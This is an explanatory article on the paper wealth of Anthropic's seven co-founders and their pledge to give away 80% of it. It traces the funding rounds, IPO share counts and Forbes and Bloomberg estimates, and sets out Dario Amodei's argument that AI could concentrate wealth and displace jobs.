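# The wealth of Dario Amodei and Anthropic's co-founders, and their pledge to give away 80% of it

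## The founders, the February 2026 funding round and the pledge

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he and his six co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. That wealth is mostly Anthropic stock, whose price rose several-fold during the year. The pledge was worth about $21 billion on January estimates and $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market listing in November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, took the $112 billion figure from the Associated Press.

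### The seven co-founders

Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei was its vice president of research and helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of its early language models, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026). He and his sister Daniela left senior posts there because they were concerned that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would compromise safety, according to Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei*. All seven left in January 2021, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), which also lists their current jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Chris Olah leads research on interpretability,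 the study of what goes on inside AI models, and Jack Clark heads the company's Anthropic Institute. The seven own nearly equal stakes, so most of what follows about Dario Amodei's fortune also applies to the other six.

People often call an eighth person, Benjamin Mann, a co-founder. He has worked at Anthropic since it began, but the company does not count him as one in its S-1, the registration document companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Mann does not belong to the Founder LLC, through which the other seven jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The size of his stake is not public.

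Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form does not limit how much shareholders can earn, and the founders' stock gains value as it would in any other company.

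### The essay, then the round

Amodei (2026) made the pledge widely known in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI published on January 26. He mentions it alongside a warning about concentrated wealth. Fore (2026) reported the pledge the next day in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, adding that other employees had also promised shares and that Anthropic said it would match them.

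At the time, Forbes estimated each co-founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion. Fore pointed out that this estimate did not account for talks in which investors were reportedly valuing Anthropic at $350 billion, nearly double the previous $183 billion. The founders therefore made their pledge before the Series G, the funding round of February 2026, but after reports of the talks had indicated that they would soon be much richer.

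On February 12, 17 days after the essay, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in its Series G, its largest funding round up to that point. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Coatue, an American investment firm, led the round. D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX co-led it, and dozens of others joined. According to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*, only OpenAI had ever raised more in a private round, with $40 billion in March 2025.

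Investors had valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion in spring 2023 and at $61.5 billion in March 2025. The company justified the new $380 billion valuation with its sales. It reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion, which is the current pace of sales projected over a full year, and said this number had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. O'Brien (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* that the company was not yet profitable.

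O'Brien also reported that part of the $30 billion came from a $15 billion investment that Nvidia and Microsoft had promised the previous November. That deal would eventually commit Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Nvidia and Microsoft stood to gain as suppliers as well as shareholders, so they may have had reasons to invest beyond the value of the shares.

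Anthropic said it would spend the new money on research, product development and infrastructure, but each founder's fortune still rose by billions of dollars.

### How a round enriches founders without paying them

An invented company, Larch, illustrates how a shareholding is valued. Ana, who runs Larch, holds 200 of its 900 issued shares, and early backers and staff hold the other 700. Employees also have options, which are rights to buy another 100 shares later at a fixed price. If they exercised all their options, Larch would have 1,000 shares. Investors call this number the fully diluted share count, and Ana's 200 shares are 20% of it. The last investor to buy in paid $1,000 a share. At that price, Larch is worth $1 million and Ana's holding is worth $200,000.

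A year later, Larch creates 250 new shares and sells them to a new investor for $2,000 each, or $500,000 in total. That money goes into Larch's bank account, and Ana receives none of it. The fully diluted count is now 1,250 shares, which come to $2.5 million at $2,000 each. This is Larch's post-money valuation, the value that the latest price puts on the whole company, including the new cash. The pre-money valuation, which excludes the investor's $500,000, is $2 million.

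Ana still has her 200 shares, but her stake has fallen from 20% of the company to 16%. Investors call this dilution. Because each share has doubled in price, her stake is now worth $400,000, so she has gained $200,000 without selling anything.

Her gain is paper wealth, the value of shares at the latest price before any sale, tax or discount. To spend it, she would have to find a buyer. The $2,000 price came from somebody who wanted 250 shares and hadn't offered to buy Ana's 200, let alone all 1,250.

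The new investor has probably bought a better kind of share, too. Ana holds ordinary shares, called common stock. Investors in private rounds mostly buy preferred stock, which often gives them the right to take their money back first if the company sells for a low price. Suppose a rival buys Larch for only $800,000. The investor takes back her $500,000, and the other 1,000 shares divide the remaining $300,000, which leaves Ana with $60,000. If all shares had ranked equally, she would have received $128,000. (This assumes that everyone else holds common stock, and ignores what employees pay to use their options.) Analysts who value a founder's common stock at the price of a preferred share therefore value it somewhat generously. Lichtenberg makes this caveat about Anthropic's last private round, whose buyers received preferred stock with rights that common holders lack.

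The same arithmetic works for the Series G. The new investors put in $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, which bought them about 7.9% of Anthropic and diluted everyone else's stake. Before the new money the company was worth $350 billion, the figure from the January talks. If Anthropic issued few other shares in between, the existing shares had risen from $183 billion to $350 billion, about 1.9 times their earlier value. At that rate, a fortune of $3.7 billion would have grown to about $7.1 billion. Forbes estimated Amodei's fortune at $7 billion after the round, according to the Wikipedia article *Dario Amodei*. Comparing the two headline valuations, $183 billion and $380 billion, would count the investors' cash as part of the founders' gain.

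The choice of share count matters even more. ABC News reported that each co-founder held 3.6% to 3.7% of Anthropic's voting common shares shortly before the listing. Lichtenberg estimated the same holdings at about 1.4% of the fully diluted shares. It makes sense to multiply only the fully diluted percentage by a valuation of the whole company. At $1.5 trillion, 1.4% is worth about $21 billion, while using 3.7% would wrongly put a co-founder's stake at more than $55 billion.

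### From the essay to the stock market

The main dates, all in 2026, run as follows.

- **January 26.** Amodei published the essay that made the pledge widely known.
- **February 12.** Anthropic announced the Series G, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion.
- **February, after the round.** Forbes put Amodei's fortune at about $7 billion. NewsX's *Who Is Dario Amodei?* linked the near-doubling to the Series G.
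- **May 28.** Anthropic (2026) announced the Series H, its last private round: $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, with Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital in the lead.
- **June 1.** Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator.
- **September 17.** Anthropic split its common stock ten for one.
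- **October 26.** The S-1 became public. As Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported, the company restated the pledge in it, as 80% of each co-founder's personal equity in Anthropic.
- **November 18.** Anthropic (2026) set the price of its initial public offering at $83 a share.
- **November 19.** The stock began trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT.

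The Series H increased the founders' wealth far more than the Series G had. The $965 billion valuation included $65 billion of new money, so the existing company was valued at $900 billion, well over twice its valuation three and a half months earlier. The September split turned each common share into ten, each worth a tenth as much, so it didn't change anyone's wealth. Series H investors had paid about $589 a share before the split, equivalent to $58.90 after it. The offering price of $83 was therefore about 41% above the last private price.

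Demand for the offering was strong. Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but ended up offering 980 million at $83 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

Founders and other existing shareholders can sell some of their own shares alongside the new ones in an offering of this kind. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) reported total sales of about $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. The company received $91.6 billion of this. Seven of its business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock directly from it.

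Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares for a little under $2 billion. The S-1 had listed all seven co-founders among the sellers, and ABC News reported that each planned to sell about $250 million worth at the price range then expected. Seven sales of that size at $74 a share, the middle of the range, would total almost exactly 23.6 million shares, so the co-founders were probably the only sellers. If so, and if they sold equal amounts, each received about $280 million before fees and tax.

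That is a little over 1% of a stake worth about $20 billion. The rest is still paper wealth. The stock opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at $97.17 and closed at $87.64 on November 23. Each co-founder has roughly 240 million shares, so the fall from the opening price reduced the value of each stake by about $5.7 billion in three trading sessions.

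## How the founders' fortunes are calculated

Almost all of each co-founder's wealth is Anthropic stock, so estimating it requires the number of shares they hold and the share price. Until October 2026, the public knew roughly what investors were paying for the stock, but not how much of it each founder had. Forbes and Bloomberg, which both publish running estimates of billionaires' fortunes, had to guess, and in May one's figure was twice the other's. Anthropic disclosed the holdings in its S-1 on October 26, and since November 19 the stock has had a new market price every trading day.

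### The formula and the shortcut

With full information, the calculation is simple:

*fortune = shares × price + options × (price − exercise price) + cash and other assets − debts*

The exercise price is what the holder of an option must pay for each share. Ana, who runs the invented company Larch, has 200 shares worth $2,000 each, or $400,000 in total. If she also held options on 10 shares with an exercise price of $500, she could pay $5,000 for stock worth $20,000, so the options would add $15,000 to her fortune. Anthropic's founders also hold restricted stock units, which are the company's promises to hand over shares once the holder meets conditions such as staying in the job for a set time. Holders pay nothing for these shares, so they count at the full share price before income tax.

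Outsiders who don't know the number of shares use a shortcut:

*fortune ≈ estimated percentage of the company × valuation of the whole company*

Apart from the exercise cost and other assets, this gives the same answer as the full formula, as long as the percentage is right and based on the same total number of shares as the valuation. But private companies announce their valuations much more often than their founders' percentages. Any error in the percentage causes a proportional error in the result. If a founder owns 1.5% of a company and a magazine credits him with 2%, its estimate of his stake's value will be a third too high. The percentage also falls whenever the company issues new shares, so an estimate that was right a year ago may be wrong now.

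### Estimates before the S-1

Forbes's January figure of $3.7 billion for each co-founder is based on the Series F funding round of September 2025, in which Anthropic raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). Dividing $3.7 billion by $183 billion gives a stake of about 2.0% for each co-founder.

Forbes's February estimate of $7 billion for Amodei is 1.84% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation. The Series G investors took 7.9% of the company, which would have cut a 2.02% stake to 1.86%, almost the same percentage. Forbes therefore seems to have adjusted its old estimate of his stake for dilution, without learning anything new about how many shares he had.

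NewsX twice used the $7 billion figure carelessly. It put the founders' charitable project at $49 billion, which is seven times $7 billion, or their entire estimated wealth. The pledged 80% would have been about $39 billion. A later NewsX profile still gave $7 billion as Amodei's current net worth, although Anthropic's valuation had by then reached $965 billion.

By then Forbes had raised its estimate. In late May, after the Series H, Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each* credited each founder with just over 1.7% of the company. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment on the stakes. The new figure again follows from the old one, $7 billion, and the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion after the Series G to $900 billion before the Series H money came in: $7 billion multiplied by 900/380 is $16.6 billion. Forbes also seems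 not to have applied a discount for the founders' shares being common stock that they could not easily sell.

Bloomberg used the same valuation but estimated less than half as much. It put each founder's stake at less than 1% of Anthropic, worth almost $8 billion, NDTV reported. That was enough to put all seven on Bloomberg's list of the world's 500 richest people, the most it had ever added from a single company.

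Forbes then lowered its estimate. About a week after the Series H, Inshorts' *Wealth of 7 Anthropic co-founders surges to $15.5 billion each* gave Forbes's new figures for each founder as a fortune of $15.5 billion and a stake of just over 1.6%. The valuation had not changed, so the estimate fell by $1.1 billion each only because Forbes now thought the founders owned less of the company. Forbes kept these figures into September, when six of the seven (all but Chris Olah) appeared on the Forbes 400 list at about $15.5 billion each, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic六创始人登福布斯400富豪榜，人均约155亿美元* (2026).

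### The share counts in the S-1

The S-1 replaced these guesses with a table of each founder's holding on September 30. Lichtenberg published the table along with the value of each holding at the Series H price. The last two columns below show the shares each founder had left after selling some in the November offering, and what those remaining shares were worth at the offering price.

| Co-founder | Shares, September 30 | Value at $58.90 | Shares after the offering | Value at $83 |
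|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | 244,173,040 | $14.4 billion | 240,794,662 | $20.0 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242,882,420 | $14.3 billion | 239,504,042 | $19.9 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242,351,170 | $14.3 billion | 238,972,792 | $19.8 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242,271,840 | $14.3 billion | 238,893,462 | $19.8 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241,408,940 | $14.2 billion | 238,030,562 | $19.8 billion |
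| Dario Amodei | 240,637,980 | $14.2 billion | 237,259,602 | $19.7 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 231,809,780 | $13.7 billion | 228,431,402 | $19.0 billion |
| **All seven** | **1,685,535,170** | **$99.3 billion** | **1,661,886,524** | **$137.9 billion** |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, ranks sixth among the seven co-founders by number of shares owned. His count excludes 4.6 million shares that he has already moved into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts, and no longer owns. He would rank first if those shares were included.

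The $112 billion figure for the pledge comes from the September share counts. At $83 each, the 1.69 billion shares were worth $139.9 billion, and 80% of that is $111.9 billion.

The counts follow the regulator's definition of beneficial ownership, which is slightly broader than ordinary ownership. They include shares that a founder holds through trusts, and 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units that the founder controls or will control within 60 days. Daniela Amodei's count also includes about 264,500 options and units belonging to her spouse. The counts exclude awards that vest later, so the table somewhat understates what the founders may eventually receive.

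Lichtenberg points out that the table doesn't give the options' exercise prices, so nobody can calculate the formula's second term exactly. The missing prices can't change the result much, because even if all 2.2 million options were worthless, each founder's holding would fall by only about $181 million at $83 a share, or less than 1%.

Benjamin Mann, whom the S-1 doesn't count as a co-founder, is not in the table, so totals for "the founders", including the $112 billion, leave out whatever he owns.

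The $58.90 price is the Series H price adjusted for the September split. Investors in that round paid $589.0095 for each of the 77.6 million Series H-1 preferred shares that Anthropic issued in May and June. Since the split, each of these shares converts into ten common shares instead of one. Multiplying Amodei's new share count by the old price would therefore give ten times the correct value.

The S-1 doesn't state the total number of shares either, so Lichtenberg estimated it from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, a company-owned fund for public purposes. The 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into the fund were 5% of the fully diluted shares on June 30, according to the S-1, so the total was about 16.9 billion. Amodei held 1.42% of that, and all seven founders together held almost exactly 10%.

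Forbes seems to have revised its estimate again after this disclosure. International Business Times' *Dario Amodei Net Worth* (2026) gives Forbes's last figure before the listing as about $13.6 billion, still at the $965 billion valuation. That implies a stake of 1.41%, very close to the one in the S-1. That estimate is about $600 million less than Amodei's shares were worth at $58.90 each, probably because the percentage and the valuation are based on different share counts. At $58.90 a share, a $965 billion company has about 16.4 billion shares, half a billion fewer than the total on June 30. Dividing Amodei's shares by the larger total gives a smaller percentage, so applying it to the $965 billion valuation slightly understates what his shares are worth.

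### Was Amodei really worth $7 billion in February?

The S-1 also provides a way to check Forbes's $7 billion estimate of Amodei's wealth, which is the best known. The estimate implies that he owned 1.84% of Anthropic in February, but he owned 1.42% on June 30. Either his percentage fell sharply in those four and a half months or Forbes overestimated it.

The Series H round explains some of the fall. Investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which gave them 6.7% of the company and reduced everyone else's percentage in proportion. A stake of 1.84% would have become 1.72%. The Public Benefit Fund may explain a bit more. If Anthropic created the fund's shares after February, and if they are part of the 16.9 billion total, they diluted the other holders by another 5%, which would bring the stake down to 1.63%.

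A drop from 1.63% to 1.42% would have required Anthropic to issue roughly 2.2 billion more shares by the end of June. At the Series H price, these would have been worth about $129 billion, twice what the company raised in that round. New stock awards for employees must account for some of the shares. Amazon also holds convertible notes, loans that it can exchange for stock, and the 16.9 billion total assumes that it exchanges all of them. But a post-money valuation normally includes existing options and notes, so only those that Anthropic issued after February, or that the February valuation left out, would count toward the 2.2 billion, and they seem unlikely to add up to that many.

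Working backwards from the Series H price gives a similar answer. The $965 billion valuation implies 16.4 billion shares, of which the round's investors bought about 1.1 billion. That leaves about 15.3 billion shares just before the round, and Amodei's 240.6 million were 1.57% of them. If the total had barely changed since February, his stake was worth about $6.0 billion at the Series G valuation. If it had grown since then by the 847 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund, his stake was worth about $6.3 billion. Starting instead from the June 30 count and removing only the effect of the Series H gives $5.8 billion.

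So the $7 billion was probably too high by about $1 billion. The earlier $3.7 billion estimate was probably too high as well, because both are based on each founder having owned about 2% of the company before the Series G. Forbes may have divided the founders' shares by too small a total, for example one that left out options employees had not yet exercised.

The S-1 table used in this check gives Amodei's holding in September, and he may have held a different number of shares in February. His February stake was worth about $0.1 billion more than these estimates if he moved the 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds between those dates, and less if he received new stock. The biggest uncertainty is how many shares Anthropic issued between the two rounds. It would have had to issue an unusually large number for the $7 billion figure to be correct, but the public figures don't rule that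 out.

Bloomberg's estimate in May was less accurate than any of Forbes's. It put each founder's fortune at almost $8 billion, when each founder's shares were worth about $14 billion at the latest price. This error still affects Bloomberg's numbers. In late November, International Business Times cited Bloomberg's index as showing that Amodei's fortune had grown by $13.8 billion, or 172%, since the start of the year, to $21.8 billion. Subtracting the gain leaves $8.0 billion, which matches Bloomberg's estimate from May and is far above anything Forbes had in January. The stock had risen only about 50% from the Series H price to the price used for the $21.8 billion estimate, so much of the 172% appears to come from Bloomberg correcting its estimate of his stake.

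### Pay and share sales

Dario Amodei's pay contributes little to his wealth. He earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Reuters story about the then-confidential prospectus. Daniela Amodei earned $16.4 million, and both of their salaries doubled to $1.4 million in July. The board has also promised them more restricted stock units this year, some of which depend on their staying with the company and others on the listing.

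Reported pay for chief executives at other technology companies varied widely in 2025. Clayton Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, received $627.5 million, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet $10.9 million and Andy Jassy of Amazon $2.1 million. Part of the difference comes from how companies report stock. On another official measure, which includes changes in the value of stock that executives have not yet fully earned, Pichai's pay was $213.9 million and Jassy's was $13.2 million. Courtney Yu, director of research at the pay-data firm Equilar, told Reuters that founders rarely need large annual pay because they can live off the shares they already own.

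The founders' shares were hard to turn into cash until the listing. In the offering, each of the seven sold 3,378,378 shares, according to International Business Times. Their combined 23,648,646 shares equal the total Anthropic reported for all selling stockholders, so the co-founders were the only existing holders who sold. Each received $280.4 million before fees and tax.

That was 1.4% of Amodei's holding. Bloomberg put his cash at about $175 million in late November, which is close to what would remain of $280 million after the top federal and Californian taxes on investment gains. Bloomberg may well have calculated the figure this way, in which case it doesn't reflect any savings he had before.

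### A fortune that changes by the minute

At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* compared this with the $20 billion fortune of Rupert Murdoch and his family. The founders' figure became outdated when trading began on November 19.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price reached $115.10 that morning, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, and then fell. It closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By the next afternoon it was about $85 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest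 from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

The following week the stock fell as low as $73.85, well under the offering price. It recovered quickly, rising about 16% on November 30 to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On December 4 it reached a record $124.17, but 17 minutes after the market opened it was down to $114.44, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. The stock joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the exchange, on December 21, and funds that track the index will then have to buy it.

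Amodei's 237.3 million remaining shares were worth the following amounts at these prices.

| Date and time | Share price | Value of Amodei's shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offering price | $83.00 | $19.7 billion |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $26.5 billion |
| November 19, morning high | $115.10 | $27.3 billion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $23.1 billion |
| November 20, afternoon | about $85 | $20.2 billion |
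| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | $17.5 billion |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $25.3 billion |
| December 4, record high | $124.17 | $29.5 billion |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | $27.2 billion |

Each $1 change in the share price changes his paper wealth by $237 million, so an eight-cent move changes it by more than his entire pay for 2025. The drop on the morning of December 4 reduced it by about $2.3 billion.

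Now that the share counts are public, the remaining differences between estimates are fairly small. Forbes estimated Amodei's fortune at $23.1 billion on November 20, the value of his remaining shares at the previous day's close. Bloomberg's estimate of $21.8 billion came after the stock fell 9.1% in a day, which cut the value of those shares by about $2.1 billion. The estimates differ by only $1.3 billion because Bloomberg adds his cash and seems to count more stock. It valued his Anthropic holding at $21.6 billion, which at that day's price means 244 or 245 million shares, about 7 million more than he had left after the offering. Bloomberg may be including the shares in donor-advised funds, or unvested awards.

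The choice of share count changes Amodei's percentage of the company but not the value of his shares. International Business Times gives his stake as 1.3%, which is right for the fully diluted count after the offering, about 18.4 billion shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez put Anthropic's market value at around $1.1 trillion when the stock was at $85. That figure covers only the roughly 13 billion shares that already exist, of which Amodei owns about 1.8%.

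The founders' rankings also change with the share price. Bloomberg's late-November estimate made Dario Amodei the 112th richest person in the world. Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's IPO, Daniela Amodei is now the world's 15th richest woman* that his sister ranked 15th among women. Both fortunes were several billion dollars larger at early December share prices.

The founders would not necessarily receive these amounts if they sold their shares. They are currently in a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell. Trading volumes give a rough idea of how much stock the market can absorb. Investors had traded about 312 million shares by shortly after noon on November 19, according to Google Finance, and first days of trading are usually far busier than ordinary ones. Amodei holds about three-quarters as many shares, and the seven founders together hold more than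 five times as many, so selling even a modest part of their combined holding at once could push the price down.

The value of the pledge varies just as widely. Eighty percent of the shares the founders kept were worth about $98 billion at the low in late November and about $165 billion at the high on December 4.

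## Why Amodei says concentrated wealth could break society

Amodei explains his worry about fortunes like his own in the fourth main part of *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that AI could make economies grow very fast while putting many people out of work, and that a few owners could collect much of the gain. They could then buy so much political influence that ordinary citizens lose theirs.

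Amodei's argument is based on the assumption that people will build what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at once. In January he thought such systems might be only a year or two away, though he acknowledged that AI might advance much more slowly than he expected.

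### Fast growth and lost jobs

Amodei suggests that powerful AI could make the economy grow by 10% to 20% a year, because it would speed up research, manufacturing and finance at the same time. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, compared with a little over seven years at 10% and less than four at 20%.

Amodei expects many people to lose their jobs. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he repeats this in the essay. He agrees with the the usual reply that technology destroys some jobs and creates others, but only as a description of the past, and he gives farming as an example. Early machines made farm workers more productive, so their wages rose. Even when machines did 90% of a job, a worker could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually machines did nearly everything and farm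 employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices.

He gives four reasons why AI may be different. It is improving faster than people can retrain. It also covers many kinds of mental work, so a graduate who can't find a job in finance may find AI doing the entry-level work in consulting and law too, along with any new jobs that appear. Within each field, AI has tended to overtake weaker workers before stronger ones, and he fears that it will create an underclass of people whose general abilities no longer earn them a living. Finally, farm workers kept their jobs for a long time by doing what machines couldn't, but AI developers look for the tasks their models do badly and train the next model on them.

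Economists have a more careful counterargument, the law of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. Suppose an AI system can draft 1,000 contracts or 2,000 translations in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or four translations. In the time each takes to do one translation, the AI system could draft half a contract, but the person could draft only a quarter of one. The person should therefore translate and the AI system should draft contracts.

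The person keeps a job, but nobody will pay more for a translation than it would cost to have the AI system do it. If an hour of the system's time costs $10, a translation is worth half a cent and the person earns two cents an hour. Amodei makes this point without numbers, and adds that even tiny costs of dealing with people could make the trade not worthwhile. For wages to collapse, though, AI has to be cheap and plentiful as well as capable. If AI time were so scarce that an hour cost $10,000, each translation would be worth $5 and the person would earn $20 an hour.

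Amodei's past forecasts give some reason to doubt that the job losses will come as quickly as he predicts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recalled Amodei's prediction in early 2025 that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. That turned out to be largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses AI was writing 20% to 40% of the code in January 2026, up from almost nothing three years earlier. Amodei was more accurate about what AI could do than about how quickly companies would use it. He tries to allow for slow adoption by forecasting the job losses over one to five years, even though he expects AI to be capable of the work sooner.

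He also agreed, when he wrote the essay, that AI was probably not displacing many workers yet. *On AI-driven Job Apocalypses and Collective Bargaining for Information* describes a split between people who want to wait for labour data and people who argue from how AI could concentrate economic power. Amodei mostly argues in the second way, but the first remedy he proposes is better data on job losses.

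### Who would collect the gains

Lost jobs don't by themselves make anyone a billionaire, and Amodei spends much less time on how the gains would reach a few owners. He imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the businesses that build on their products taking in about $3 trillion a year. Investors might value them at about $30 trillion, and some personal fortunes would run "well into the trillions". A footnote shows where the revenue figure comes from. He puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year, and supposes that one company does a quarter of this work at a fifth of what people would charge:

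*$60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.20 = $3 trillion*

On the same numbers, the businesses that buy AI would at first gain more than the company that sells it. People would have earned $15 trillion for the work, and the AI company charges $3 trillion, so its customers save $12 trillion, or four-fifths of the lost wages. If those businesses compete hard with one another, they will cut their prices, and most of the savings will end up with consumers, including people who have lost their jobs. If they face little competition, they can keep the savings as profit.

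Economists divide national income into labour's share, which is mainly wages, and capital's share, which is mainly profits, interest and rent. In this example capital's share rises even if customers pass on every dollar they save, because wages fall by $15 trillion and the AI company takes in $3 trillion. It would rise much less if the displaced workers found other jobs at similar pay. So whether AI raises capital's share depends largely on whether people can find new work, which Amodei's farming comparison does not settle. A smaller share of income would not make workers poorer if prices fell faster than wages.

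Competition can also make things worse. *When the Algorithm Comes for You* summarises the AI layoff trap, a 2026 model by the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. In the model, a company that replaces workers keeps all the savings but shares the resulting loss of customers with its rivals.

Suppose 20 companies each employ workers who cost $100 million a year, and AI could do the same work for $30 million. A company that automates saves $70 million. Its former workers then spend $80 million less on the industry's products, which costs each of the 20 companies $4 million. (For simplicity, this treats lost sales as lost profit.) The company comes out $66 million ahead, so it automates. The other 19 companies have the same incentive. Once all 20 have automated, each has saved $70 million and lost $80 million, so everyone in the industry is worse off, while the AI suppliers collect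 $600 million.

In this example the gains move from a whole industry to the companies that supply its AI, which fits Amodei's fear quite well. But it's a theoretical result, and its importance depends on how much displaced workers cut their spending and how soon they find other jobs.

Economists also disagree about whether competition among technology companies would push their profits back down. In *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, Mordecai Kurz (2024) argued that it would not, because one or a few companies with the best technology come to dominate each industry, and newcomers don't restore competition unless governments step in.

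Anthropic's accounts don't settle the question. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. Much of what customers pay for Claude will therefore go to the owners of data centers and chipmakers. Anthropic would need annual profits of $60 billion to earn even 4% on its $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering price.

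The founders' fortunes therefore depend mostly on future profits. If competition passes nearly all of AI's benefits to users, Anthropic will never earn those profits and its shares will lose much of their value. The current share price implies that investors expect the company to keep a substantial part of the gains, but they may be wrong.

Even a $30 trillion company would not necessarily produce trillion-dollar fortunes. If Anthropic were worth that much and issued no more shares, Dario Amodei's 1.3% stake would be worth about $390 billion, and the seven co-founders together would have about $2.7 trillion. A person would need to own 3.3% of such a company to have $1 trillion. The fortunes Amodei describes would probably belong to people who kept larger stakes than his, or who owned parts of several such companies.

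### Rockefeller, Musk and the size of the economy

Amodei argues that wealth is already more concentrated than at any time in US history. He compares Elon Musk, the richest person today, with John D. Rockefeller, the oil magnate who was the richest industrialist of the Gilded Age in the late 19th century. He puts Rockefeller's fortune at about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Musk had about $700 billion.

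US GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so $600 billion is about 2% of it, and Musk's $700 billion is about 2.3%.

The figure for Rockefeller is less certain. Forbes's first list of the richest Americans, in 1918, estimated his wealth at about $1.2 billion, or 1.6% of the roughly $76 billion the country produced in a year. The same share of today's output would be about $470 billion, which would put Musk even further ahead of him. The table applies this measure to the Anthropic co-founders' remaining shares, valued at the offering price of $83.

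| Fortune | Amount | US output in a year | Fortune as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| John D. Rockefeller, 1918 | $1.2 billion | about $76 billion | 1.6% |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | $700 billion | about $30 trillion | 2.3% |
| All seven co-founders, November 2026 | $138 billion | about $30 trillion | 0.46% |
| Dario Amodei, November 2026 | $19.7 billion | about $30 trillion | 0.07% |

By this measure, Amodei is roughly one thirty-fifth as rich as Musk was in January. Amodei warns mainly about fortunes far larger than his own, although his could grow.

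These percentages compare the wealth a person holds at one moment with GDP, which measures a year's production, so they don't mean that Rockefeller or Musk owned 2% of the country. Amodei acknowledges this in a footnote, but defends the ratio as a reasonable benchmark because a nation's total wealth is harder to measure.

A comparison of two men could also mislead if either was unusual for his time. The economist Paul Krugman avoided both problems in *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* by comparing the five richest Americans of 1918 with the 15 richest of 2025, since the population had more than tripled, and measuring their fortunes against total US wealth as well as GDP. By both measures, wealth was much more concentrated in 2025. Krugman's *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?* reports that Gabriel Zucman, an economist who studies inequality, also finds that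 the very richest hold a larger share of wealth now than at the Gilded Age's peak.

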